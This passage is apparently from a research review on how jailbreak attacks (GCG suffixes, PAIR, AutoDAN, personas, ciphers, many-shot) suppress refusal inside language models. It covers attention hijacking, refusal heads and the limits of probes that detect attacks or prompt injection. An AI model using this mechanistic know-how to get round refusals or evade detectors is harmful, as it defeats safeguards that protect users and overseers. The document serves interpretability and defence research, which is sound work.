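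Training data may explain some of the variation. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) argues that refusal becomes concentrated when the refusals in the training data all start alike. He measures the variety of their first tokens by a quantity called stable rank, where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that start with token $k$:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

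The effective number of refusal openings is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token, and 4 if four opening tokens are equally common. In OLMo-2 1B, when openings were more varied, refusal signals were spread over more dimensions and removing one direction had less effect.

### One mechanism or two

Suppose refusal has two parts, each with a strength of 4 for a plain harmful request. Attack A lowers the second part to 0.5 and leaves the first at 4. Attack B does the reverse. Researchers who measured only the first part would see no change under attack A and wrongly conclude that it works without suppressing refusal.

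Both attacks reduce the total from 8 to 4.5 but lower different parts, so it is equally fair to say that they share one mechanism, less refusal, or that they have two. Strengthening each part by the same fixed amount under each attack would distinguish these readings. The table uses an amount of 3, and its last two columns compare a model that refuses when the total is above 5 with one that refuses only when each part is above 3.

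| Condition | First part | Second part | Total must exceed 5 | Each part must exceed 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Plain request | 4 | 4 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Attack A | 4 | 0.5 | Answers | Answers |
| A, first part strengthened | 7 | 0.5 | Refuses | Answers |
| A, second part strengthened | 4 | 3.5 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Attack B | 0.5 | 4 | Answers | Answers |
| B, first part strengthened | 3.5 | 4 | Refuses | Refuses |
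| B, second part strengthened | 0.5 | 7 | Refuses | Answers |

If two attacks each weaken a different part of the refusal signal, the effect of strengthening one part depends on how the parts combine. If refusal depends on their sum, strengthening either part stops both attacks, because it makes up for a loss in the other. If refusal requires each part separately, strengthening a part stops only the attack that weakened it, which gives a double dissociation. The cones of refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found look more like the first case, since adding any one direction is enough to cause refusal.

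Restoring each part to its normal level would not distinguish the two models. Under attack A, restoring the first part changes nothing in either model because that part is already normal, while restoring the second brings back refusal in both. Under attack B, restoring the first part brings back refusal in both models, and restoring the second changes nothing. These results would still show that the attacks have different causes before the decision.

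Researchers also need to choose the parts of refusal before they look at the attacks. An activation has thousands of dimensions, and any successful jailbreak will lower its projection onto some of them, so researchers who chose afterward could explain away every high refusal signal. For PAIR, they could find independent directions that control refusal of plain requests, then check whether successful PAIR prompts lower the projection onto any of them more than failed ones do. The case for an unmeasured part of refusal would be strong if strengthening a lowered direction by a fixed amount restored refusal of PAIR prompts without making the model refuse harmless rewrites in the same style.

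## Where in the prompt and at which layers attacks act

Two attacks may lower the same refusal signal in different places. For example, a suffix might keep information about the request from reaching the template tokens, while a cipher might keep the model from interpreting the request. Researchers can look for such differences without first determining how many directions represent refusal. However, an attack's effect may be easiest to see at a different layer from the one where it arises.

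### Readable layers and causal layers

A change made to the residual stream at one layer stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The last template token shows this clearly because its text is the same with and without an attack. If $\Delta$ means the jailbroken value minus the plain one, the difference on reaching layer $L$ is:

$$\Delta x^{(L)} = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\big(\Delta\text{Attn}^{(l)} + \Delta\text{MLP}^{(l)}\big)$$

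The first difference between the two runs must enter through attention, because the MLP takes only the token's own activation as input, and that activation is still identical in both runs. Differences accumulate after that.

Suppose layer 10 normally adds 3 to the refusal signal and layer 20 doubles the signal, so a plain request ends with a signal of 6. If an attack reduces layer 10's contribution to 1, the signal ends at 2. The gap between the two prompts is 2 after layer 10 and 4 after layer 20. A probe would therefore separate them best in the late layers, even though the attack interfered only at layer 10.

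Finding the causal layer requires intervening on what one layer, or a small group of layers, adds to the residual stream. Replacing the template token's whole residual stream at a late layer is less informative because it also replaces everything earlier layers added.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *TERM* that the best layer to monitor can be far from the best layer to alter. Their defence monitors attention entropy, which is 0 when attention falls on a single token and 1 when it spreads evenly. If the entropy rises above its level for the prompt, the defence shrinks or reverses what a layer adds to the most recent tokens. In Llama-3.1 8B, they chose the monitored and altered layers separately. Every combination blocked 94% to 100% of attacks, averaged over GCG and a mixed set of handwritten jailbreaks. The table gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the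 model failed to answer.

| Monitored layer | Altered layer 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 11.2% | 5.6% | 98.8% |
| 12 | – | 1.2% | 11.2% | 7.6% | 98.8% |
| 16 | – | – | 10.8% | 6.4% | 98.8% |
| 24 | – | – | – | 6.8% | 96.8% |
| 32 | – | – | – | – | 96.4% |

The choice of which layer to alter mattered far more than the choice of which to monitor. The results for layer 32 may have little to do with refusal, because Dang and colleagues counted any answer without substance as a refusal, and changing the final layer could garble the text. Even so, a signal from layer 12 was useful for controlling the model at layer 12 but nearly useless at layer 32.

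Which layers can be used to detect harmful requests also depends on the harmless prompts used for comparison. In many of the models Dang and colleagues tested, attention entropy separated harmful requests from school maths problems almost perfectly across a broad range of layers. When they replaced the maths problems with ordinary harmless instructions, attention entropy did little better than chance at many of those layers.

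### How suffixes reach the answer

The most detailed evidence about where attacks act concerns GCG suffixes. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2 2B, each 20 tokens long and optimised for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

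Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked one group of tokens at a time from attending to the suffix, in all layers, so that no information could pass directly from the suffix to that group. When they blocked the template tokens, nearly every attack failed. Blocking other groups, such as the opening words of the answer, stopped attacks only occasionally.

When the route through the template was cut, the answer's tokens could still attend to the suffix directly, but that was rarely enough for the jailbreak to work. The suffix therefore has most of its effect before the answer begins.

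A GCG suffix might act through the template tokens only by making the model start its answer with a word of agreement, which would make GCG an indirect form of prefilling. To test this, Ben-Tov and colleagues prefilled the agreeable opening and again blocked the route from the suffix to the template tokens. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. These suffixes must therefore do more at the template tokens than set the first words of the answer.

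They also tested whether changes at the template tokens are enough to make an attack work. They formed 300 pairs of prompts in which both made the same request but only one had jailbroken the model. They then copied the attention outputs at the template tokens, in all layers, from the successful prompt into the failed one. This made most of the failed prompts work, and also copying the outputs at the first few answer tokens raised the success rate slightly. The copied outputs include what the template tokens took from the request and from each other, so this test does not isolate the suffix's contribution.

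### How strongly suffixes dominate

The knockout and the patching both covered every layer at once. They identify the tokens through which a suffix acts, but not the layers. To compare layers, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from each part of the prompt. Let $y_i$ be the vector that token $i$ contributes at one layer, summed over attention heads, and let $y$ be the sum over all tokens. The dominance score of a group of tokens $T$ is:

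$$D_T = \frac{\big(\sum_{i \in T} y_i\big)\cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the request contributes (1, 0), the suffix (2, 3) and everything else (0, 1). The total is (3, 4), with a squared length of 25. The request scores 3/25, or 0.12, the suffix 0.72 and everything else 0.16. The scores always add up to 1. An attention weight alone would be less informative, because a token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute only a short vector.

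For one harmful request with a GCG suffix, the request's score faded after about layer 7 of Gemma's 26, and the suffix dominated the last template token after layer 15. Neither happened with a suffix of exclamation marks. Ben-Tov and colleagues then compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds on 30 harmful requests, averaging over the upper half of the layers. The other kinds were random text, irrelevant facts, style instructions, demands for a harmless opening, and a handwritten jailbreak demanding agreement. GCG suffixes dominated the last template token more than 1.5 times as strongly as any of these. All the suffixes were about 20 tokens long, so length can't explain the difference.

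The handwritten jailbreak was short and came after the request, like a GCG suffix. The comparison included no ciphers and no personas that put hundreds of tokens before the request, so it shows that GCG is unusual among suffixes but doesn't establish a difference between attack families.

Across 350 suffixes, those that worked on more requests tended to have higher dominance scores. The correlation was strongest in layers 18 to 21 (0.55 at layer 20) and absent in the first and last layers. It also appeared when Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance only on prompts that the model had refused. Strong dominance seems to make a suffix more likely to succeed without determining the outcome of any one request.

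Weakening the effect stops many GCG attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens by attention weight and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their size. On test sets in which 60% of GCG prompts had worked, the success rate fell to 9% in Gemma-2 2B, 16% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% in Llama-3.1 8B. Scores on MMLU fell by no more than one point. This supports a causal role for the strongest contributions in GCG attacks, but the test did not include other families.

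### Attention slipping in other families

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, argue that a loss of attention to the harmful request is common to all jailbreaks. For each attention head, they added up the attention that the last token of the prompt pays to the request. They then divided the total under attack by the total for the request alone:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{p_{\text{attack}}}{p_{\text{plain}}}$$

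In a test of GCG on 100 harmful requests with a 60-token suffix, the median attention rate across all layers and heads of Gemma-2 9B fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The rate also fell in Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Attention weights add up to 1, so any added text takes some attention from the request, which may be why the rate started below 1. The suffix stayed the same length throughout the search, so its length can't explain the later fall.

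Hu and colleagues could not follow AutoDAN and many-shot prompts from failure to success in the same way, so they took finished attacks and replaced between 0% and 100% of the attack's text with the letter "x". Attacks that kept more of their original text worked more often and had a lower attention rate.

Replacing the text in this way keeps the prompt at roughly the same length, which matters for long attacks. If attention were spread evenly over a 40-token prompt, a 20-token request would receive half of it. Adding 600 tokens of persona would leave the request with about 3%, an attention rate of 0.06, whether or not the persona jailbroke the model. But a row of x's may receive less attention than prose, so any meaningful text might draw attention away from the request, even if it doesn't jailbreak the model.

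Ben-Tov and colleagues address this problem for GCG by comparing it with irrelevant facts and style instructions, which are meaningful text of the same length. AutoDAN and many-shot prompts need a similar comparison, perhaps with harmless stories and dialogues, because their low attention rates may just result from adding readable text.

Hu and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect by sharpening attention, which concentrates it on fewer tokens. When they applied this to successful prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot attacks, 28% still worked in Gemma, 47% in Llama and 75% in Mistral. Sharpening may have lowered the success rate by returning attention to the request, which would be good causal evidence. But as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, it may instead have concentrated attention on the attack's text, so that the model lost track of the request and couldn't answer it.

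### One effect or two

Hu and colleagues measured what the request loses, while the main result from Ben-Tov and colleagues concerns what the suffix gains, so the findings don't necessarily conflict even though GCG is exceptional in one and typical in the other.

Suppose a persona and a suffix each reduce the request's share of attention from 50% to 15%, which is an attention rate of 0.3. The suffix might shift the lost attention to a few tokens whose contributions all point the same way, which would give it a high dominance score. The persona might spread that attention over hundreds of tokens whose contributions partly cancel out, so it would not take over the template token as the suffix would.

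Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that successful GCG suffixes suppressed the request's own contribution more than the other suffixes did. Their results fit either a single effect that is stronger in GCG or two effects, a loss of the request's contribution that is common to many attacks and a takeover specific to optimised suffixes.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by restoring the request's contribution to the template tokens to its level without an attack, while leaving the attack's contribution unchanged. If refusal returned under both attacks, the loss of the request's contribution would explain both. If it returned only under the persona, the suffix must also suppress refusal in another way.

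Role play seems to disrupt the same stretch of the prompt. The drop that Chowdhury and colleagues measured came between the request and the start of the assistant's turn, though much of it occurred even when the attack failed.

Attacks that use ciphers or code may act earlier. A model could attend fully to an encoded request and still not refuse, because the activations there don't represent the harm. Chua and colleagues found a low harmfulness signal at the end of CodeAttack requests, which fits this account. If this is right, the attention rate should matter much less for these attacks, and restoring attention to the request should do little to stop them. Hu and colleagues' main experiments did not include an encoding attack.

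### What late attention heads reveal

*JailbreakLens*, first posted in 2024, compares more attack families layer by layer than the attention studies do. It covers seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models with up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 400 prompts from pairs of harmful requests and harmless rewordings, and trained probes on the last token at each layer.

In Llama-2 7B, the probes classified most of the attacks as safe in roughly the first 10 layers. In the last 10, they still classified the attacks based on code, nested fiction and disguised tasks as safe, but classified AutoDAN and PAIR as harmful. This late difference is more reliable than the early results because the probes approached 99% accuracy on ordinary prompts only from about layer 10. An earlier "safe" classification may just mean that the model had not yet processed the request.

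The researchers also looked for attention heads that push the model towards refusing or agreeing. They scored each head by how much its output $o$ favours a typical refusal word over a typical word of agreement, using the vectors $w$ that the model uses to turn activations into word scores:

$$\text{refusal score} = o \cdot w_{\text{refuse}} - o \cdot w_{\text{agree}}$$

In Llama-2 7B, the strongest refusal head was at layer 21 and the strongest agreement head at layer 26. The method favours late layers because it measures only what each head writes directly towards the output. If a head at layer 10 switches on the refusal head at layer 21, the method does not count the earlier head's contribution. An attack's effect is therefore visible at these late layers, but the attack may have acted at much earlier ones.

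The table shows how active the heads were under each attack. A value of 1 is the refusal heads' level for a plain harmful request and the agreement head's level for a harmless request.

| Attack | Llama-2 7B refusal head | Llama-2 7B agreement head | Vicuna 7B refusal head |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| PAIR (rewriting by a model) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompt) | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
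| GPTFuzz (altered templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon (code) | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (disguised task) | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

*JailbreakLens* concludes that every attack suppresses refusal components and strengthens agreement components. But in these figures, GCG and PAIR leave Llama-2's refusal head at its full level and raise the agreement head, while GPTFuzz lowers the refusal head and hardly changes the agreement head. This looks like a clear difference between families, and it resembles the contrast between lowering the refusal signal and raising the tendency to answer.

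The pattern does not hold in Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2 7B whose key heads are in the same positions. In Vicuna, the code attack leaves the refusal head at its full level and PAIR lowers it. An attack family's signature can therefore differ at the same head even between closely related models. The researchers did not intervene on the heads, so the figures don't show which of these changes made an attack work.

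Some successful attacks took effect during the response, too late for measurements on the prompt to detect. The model began by refusing and then answered anyway. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active for the first few words and became inactive as the model began to give harmful instructions. A high refusal signal at the last template token was accurate in such a case, because the model did start to refuse.

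*JailbreakLens* found that for some PAIR prompts in Llama-2 7B, refusal words stayed the most likely opening from the middle layers to the last. If Llama-3.1 8B also tends to refuse at first and then comply, that could explain why PAIR succeeds despite its high refusal signal in Chua and colleagues' study, without assuming that part of refusal went unmeasured. Researchers could check this by sorting successful PAIR answers by whether they begin with a refusal.

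### Early layers in attribution graphs

While *JailbreakLens* locates differences in late layers, *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* reports one in the first six. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues studied 30 pairs of prompts on Llama-2 7B, each with a harmless request and an attack. They traced how features in one layer influence features in the next, and gave each path a weight $A$ by multiplying the influences along it. They then measured how much the 20 strongest paths changed:

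$$R = \frac{\lvert A_{\text{attack}} - A_{\text{harmless}} \rvert}{A_{\text{harmless}}}$$

In layers 0 to 5, the average change had a correlation of 0.46 with attack success ($p = 0.01$). But only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Three of those moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one through a linking subject, and the fourth had a similar structure. All the persona, prefix and hypothetical attacks failed, so the study can't show whether successful attacks from different families take different paths.

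When Wagle and colleagues extended the analysis to layers 0 to 15, the correlation with success fell to 0.21 ($p = 0.26$). They attribute the drop to layers 3 and 5 to 10, where their features reproduce the model's computation poorly. But the shorter analysis already included layers 3 and 5, where the features explain only 21% and 44% of the variation. Across the 30 pairs, the measurements from the two analyses had a correlation of only −0.06. The link with success depends on which layers the researchers include, so it is weak evidence that jailbreaks act early.

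Their intervention did not locate the cause either. For each of the four successful attacks, they switched off the three features that the attack had activated most strongly, and the model still did not refuse. The attacks may work through many features at once, as Wagle and colleagues suggest, or the most active features may not have been the important ones.

### Families at one layer, and over time

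Dang and colleagues plotted seven attack families, including the AIM persona, a cipher and GCG, at layer 12 of Llama-3.1 8B. For each prompt, they averaged what the layer added over up to eight steps of generation. The families occupied different regions, with some overlap between families and with harmless prompts. The authors treat the plots as qualitative and note that the plots don't settle whether the families share a safety direction.

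The separation may reflect only the prompts' wording, since all the AIM prompts share one persona. The plot also covers only one layer, so we can't tell from it at which layer the separation began.

A second analysis compares when the families become detectable. Dang and colleagues monitored 650 jailbreak prompts on each of three models without intervening, with 50 prompts from GCG and 100 from each of the other families. On Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B, attention entropy detected many of the AIM, multilingual and disguised-task prompts within the first few steps. A measure of sudden changes in entropy quickly detected the cipher prompts on all three models. That measure detected nothing before the first word of the answer, so it reflects a change that occurs when the answer starts. Entropy itself can flag a prompt before then.

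The difference in timing may be real, but neither measure indicates whether the attack works. Without any defence, Qwen resisted 92% of the AIM prompts and none of the cipher prompts, yet both families were detectable. The sudden change under the cipher might come from the switch to encoded text, which could be tested with a harmless conversation in the same cipher.

### A direct comparison

None of these studies compares a cipher, a persona and a suffix by intervening at each layer of the same model. The most informative interventions tested different attacks on different models. Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked information from suffixes mainly in Gemma-2 2B, while Chowdhury and colleagues replaced components in role-play attacks on Llama-3.1 8B, so their results can't be compared layer by layer.

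To compare attacks directly, researchers could block attention to the attack's text in a few layers at a time. For a suffix, they would block attention from the template tokens. For a persona placed before the request, they would also have to block attention from the request's own tokens, which can attend to text before them but not to a suffix after them. For a cipher, they could replace the activations at the encoded request with those from the plain request, one layer at a time, after matching the requests' lengths.

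In the cipher test, replacing the activations should restore refusal only up to the layer where information from the request has finished moving to the template tokens, because later replacements would no longer affect those tokens. If the families act at different stages, the interventions should restore refusal at different layers, in a consistent order that also appears in a second model.

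## Probes that fail on attack types they were not trained on

Researchers can also compare attack families by training a probe on some of them and testing it on an attack left out of training. If every attack changes the same signal inside the model and the probe has learned that signal, the probe should work on the new attack. If it fails, either the attacks don't all change the same signal or the probe has learned something else.

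### Predicting which attacks succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. The methods included personas, optimised suffixes, prefix instructions and invented dialogues. The paper reports 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500. The other 300 may be the original requests without any attack.

Kirch and colleagues ran the prompts on five models, and an automatic judge labelled each attempt a success or a failure. The probes had to predict this label from activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers, before the model wrote anything. The researchers compared a linear probe, an MLP with one hidden layer of eight units, and a small transformer. The data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would score 50%.

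Probes tested on attacks that also appeared in their training data were over 80% accurate in Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate in Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and left each one out of the training data in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out attacks was typically under 70%, many individual scores were below 50%, and only a few probes exceeded 80%. The exception was Ministral, where all three kinds of probe did consistently better. Kirch and colleagues note that this model had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

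They conclude that different attacks exploit distinct, non-overlapping features of the prompt. But they note that they call a feature "universal" only if it is simple enough for current probes to detect, so all jailbreaks may share a feature that none of their probes could find.

An earlier version by Kirch, Field and Casper covers only Gemma 7B but gives more detail. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 93% on known attacks to an average of 64% on nine held-out ones, and the MLP's fell from 87% to 59%. The probes in the two versions learned from quite different labels because the attack success rates changed a lot. A prompt with five invented dialogues worked on 83% of requests in the earlier version, whereas no attack on Gemma 7B exceeded 35% in the later one.

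### How much of the failure could be chance

Many of the test sets were small. To balance successes and failures, researchers can use only as many of each as there are of the rarer outcome. In Llama-3.2 3B, the best attack succeeded on 14% of requests. If the judge labelled all 300, that gives 42 successes and a balanced test set of 84 prompts. For a probe with 70% accuracy, the standard error is:

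$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{84}} = 0.05$$

Even in the best case for that model, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 80%. An attack that worked on 5% of requests would leave only 30 test prompts, giving a standard error of about 9 points. A probe that guessed at random would score 40% or lower on such a set almost one time in five. With ten attacks and three kinds of probe, a few scores below chance are unsurprising.

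Attacks that nearly always work have the same problem because they produce few failures. The AIM persona succeeded on over 90% of requests in Ministral, which left fewer than 60 prompts for a balanced test.

Chance can't explain the drop in the averages, though. The nine test sets in the earlier version had 62 to 202 prompts each, and 1,076 in total. If the prompts were independent, the linear probe's average of 64% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The average is far below the probe's 93% on known attacks, but both it and the MLP's 59% are well above 50%. The true uncertainty is larger because the same 300 requests recur in every attack, and another nine attacks might give a different average. Even so, the probes seem to have learned something that carried over to new attacks, which is hard to explain if the features don't overlap at all.

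### How transfer can fail when the mechanism is the same

A probe learns whatever best predicts the label in its training data, even if that isn't what causes the outcome. Suppose that all attacks work in the same way, and the model answers whenever its refusal signal is below 5. The activations also encode request length. Long requests happen to succeed more often in persona attacks, while short ones succeed more often in cipher attacks because the model can decode them more reliably. A probe trained only on persona attacks could therefore learn to associate length with success and make wrong predictions on ciphers, even though both attacks work in the same way.

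A simple linear probe trained on the personas takes the difference between the mean activations of successes and failures as its weights. With $R$ as the refusal signal and $L$ as the length feature, its score is:

$$s = -2(R - 5) + 8(L - 5)$$

It predicts an answer if the score is positive. The numbers below are invented.

| Prompt | Refusal signal | Length feature | What the model does | Score | Prediction |
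|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| Persona, long request | 4 | 9 | Answers | 34 | Answers |
| Persona, short request | 6 | 1 | Refuses | −34 | Refuses |
| Cipher, short request | 4 | 2 | Answers | −22 | Refuses |
| Cipher, long request | 6 | 8 | Refuses | 22 | Answers |

The probe classifies every persona prompt correctly but misclassifies every cipher prompt, although the refusal signal determines the outcome in both families. If 60% of the cipher prompts followed this reversed pattern and the rest behaved like the persona prompts, accuracy on the ciphers would be 40%. A probe with no useful information would average 50%. A score reliably below chance therefore means that the probe uses a feature related to success in both families, but in opposite directions.

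The probes in the Gemma experiment could also have used the attack's format as a shortcut. Their test set had 440 prompts, a fifth of the data, so the full set had about 2,200 prompts, half of them successes. The five-dialogue prompt and the AIM persona together succeeded about 450 times, roughly 40% of those successes. They failed only about 150 times, out of more than 9,000 failures across all attacks. If Kirch and colleagues balanced the outcomes only in total, and not within each attack, a probe could do well on known attacks partly by recognising these two formats. Recognising the format would not help on a held-out attack, where every prompt has the same format and half of them succeed.

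Transfer can also fail because the probe's threshold is wrong for the new attack. Suppose a probe predicts success above a score of 5, and a new family's successes score 4 while its failures score 2. The probe labels them all failures, which gives 50% accuracy if there are equal numbers of each, yet a threshold of 3 would separate them perfectly. AUC avoids this problem because it measures how often a success scores higher than a failure, regardless of the threshold. Kirch and colleagues reported accuracy, so their results don't show whether the threshold was misplaced or the signal was missing.

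The same threshold can produce very different error rates on different data. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe whose threshold blocked 1% of ordinary instructions but 26% of the harmless prompts in a jailbreak benchmark. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares two detectors, training them on one dataset and testing them on another, in all 12 possible pairings. When trained on one of the datasets, a standard classifier wrongly flagged an average of 47% of harmless prompts and missed 17% of harmful ones. The other detector flagged 33% and missed 26%, so part of its gain came from accepting more missed harmful prompts in exchange for fewer false alarms.

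Labeling errors could have a similar effect. If the automatic judge mislabels answers in one family more often than in others, a probe that tracks the true outcome will look worse on that family. Kirch and colleagues compared their judge with another and found similar success rates across attacks and models, with a correlation of 0.82, but the two judges could still have labeled individual prompts differently.

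### Steering with a probe

Kirch and colleagues also tested whether their probes had found features that affect the model's behaviour. They added the linear probe's weights to the activations or subtracted them. With the MLP probe, they used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the probe predicted success or failure more strongly. They chose strengths for these changes that left the model's scores on the MMLU knowledge test nearly unchanged.

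In the earlier version, Gemma 7B gave harmful answers to 17% of the test requests without intervention. Steering towards jailbreak success raised this to 26% with the linear probe and 74% with the MLP. Steering away from it lowered the rate to 12% with the linear probe and 6% with the MLP. In the later version, the MLP had the same advantage across the five models, including Ministral.

The MLP had therefore learned features that affect whether a model answers, even though it transferred slightly worse than the linear probe in the Gemma experiment. But the steering doesn't show that different attacks use different features, because the later version tested it on 100 plain requests, with probes trained on a mixture of attacks. The result could come from one feature shared by many attacks or from several features, each specific to one family.

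Ball and colleagues' steering results suggest that different jailbreak types have something in common internally. Their attacks, which included the evil confidant persona, the Wikipedia article and GCG, overlapped with those of Kirch and colleagues, yet a steering vector from one type usually stopped the others. The two studies used different models, but their results need not conflict even without that difference. A steering vector works if any part of it restores refusal, while a probe has to weigh all its features correctly, so one misleading feature can spoil its predictions.

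### Probes for harmfulness

A probe for attack success and a probe for harmfulness measure different things. If a persona attack fails, the success probe should give a low score, but the harmfulness probe should still give a high one because the request is just as harmful. Success probes are more directly relevant to how jailbreaks work. Harmfulness probes are useful for finding attacks that hide the harm, provided that they do detect harmfulness.

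Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that such probes often detect something simpler. They trained probes on one dataset of harmful requests, using the instruction dataset Alpaca for harmless examples. Accuracy on new prompts from the same datasets was at least 98%. They then tested the probes on harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench.

| Model | Harmful training data | Same datasets | HarmBench | AdvBench |
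|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

These are collections of harmful requests, not of different jailbreak methods, so differences between attack mechanisms can't explain the sharp drop in probe performance. The drop is also larger than the one Kirch and colleagues found between attacks. A probe's failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that two attacks work differently.

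Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of each request and keeping its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama-3.1 8B probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca classified only 21% of the altered AdvBench requests as harmless. This rose to 96% after a language model paraphrased the altered requests, so the phrasing had caused most of the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes when the training and test prompts came from the same dataset.

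If the harmful training examples were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, a probe could learn to tell questions from instructions. It would then classify AdvBench's harmful instructions as harmless, which may explain the near-zero scores.

Probes can also transfer almost perfectly between datasets of plain harmful requests. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe trained on JailbreakBench detected all 520 AdvBench requests and 398 of 400 from HarmBench. Many requests in JailbreakBench and AdvBench use the same direct verbs, such as "make" and "create", which probably helped. A probe that detects plain requests can still miss attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a mid-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack,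 which adjusts to the defences it faces.

### Harmfulness probes on unfamiliar attacks

Latent Guard, the detector based on Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness score, is a more direct test across attack families. Its reference clusters came from plain requests, so every jailbreak was new to it, but it still caught 75% of the successful persuasion prompts on Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues report that it was comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3 8B across jailbreak methods, and their slides list persuasion and harmless requests the model wrongly refused as its main strengths.

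A measure of harmfulness learned from plain requests can also detect a new kind of attack. But the 75% detection rate doesn't measure how often Latent Guard would flag harmless requests written in the same persuasive style, so Latent Guard might have detected some of the attacks by their style rather than their harmfulness.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) provide the strongest evidence that probes can transfer. They trained linear probes to detect malicious input using 13 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chat, leaving out one dataset at a time. On the left-out datasets, the probe had an AUC of 0.93 in Llama-3.1 8B and 0.96 in Qwen3.5 9B, but 0.74 in Gemma-4 12B. When they added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, the probe's AUC in Gemma rose to 0.93.

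Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the AUC about as much as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign". According to David and Fomin, the directions for different sources were scattered in Gemma, and the added instruction aligned them. Someone who had tested Gemma without the instruction might have concluded that each source had its own signature. But the instruction gives the model a new task, so the common direction may come from that task rather than from something the attacks already shared.

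The results for Llama-3.1 8B look very different from those in *False Sense of Security*, which studied the same model. Training on many datasets probably helps, because a shortcut that works in one is less likely to work in all of them. David and Fomin also used AUC, which doesn't penalise a misplaced threshold. Their test is easier in one respect, because an attack family in the left-out dataset can also appear in the training datasets.

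Shortcuts may not explain every failure. David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin in which leaving out a dataset lowered the AUC of similar classifiers by 8 to 16 points. Fomin tested the causal effect of dataset-specific features and found that they did not account for the drop.

New wording can lower a detector's accuracy even within one family. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) tested JBShield, a detector that reads activations. It was 77% to 91% accurate across four models on jailbreaks from the PAIR collection, but 60% to 75% accurate in the same models on a larger set of new goal and framing combinations written by GPT-4.1. Farzam and colleagues then trained a network to separate information about a request's goal from its framing, and found that the two signals were strongest at different layers. A probe trained on one family at one layer could therefore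 depend mostly on the framing, which is the part most likely to change in another family.

### Detecting an attack and predicting its success

Transfer can also succeed without showing that attacks share a mechanism. Prompt injection, a related problem, shows this clearly. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is processing, such as a web page, to make the model abandon its assigned task. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained one probe to detect whether an injection was present and another to predict whether the model would follow it. Both probes used the share of attention that each attention head gave to the developer's instructions:

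$$\rho = \frac{\text{attention to instructions}}{\text{attention to instructions} + \text{attention to data}}$$

Qin and colleagues trained a separate presence probe on each of six attack types and tested every probe on all six, using Qwen3 8B and four combinations of task and instructions. The AUC was 1.000 in every case, so a probe trained on only one type of injection could detect all the others.

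The presence score predicted poorly whether an injection worked, with an AUC of 0.707, while the probe trained on the outcome reached 0.953. In Qwen3 8B, the presence probe used about 10 attention heads for each task, while the outcome probe typically used 100 to 300, most of them different. The matrix therefore shows that all six types of injection draw attention in a recognisable way, but not that they take control of the model in the same way. Showing that would require running the same test on the outcome probe.

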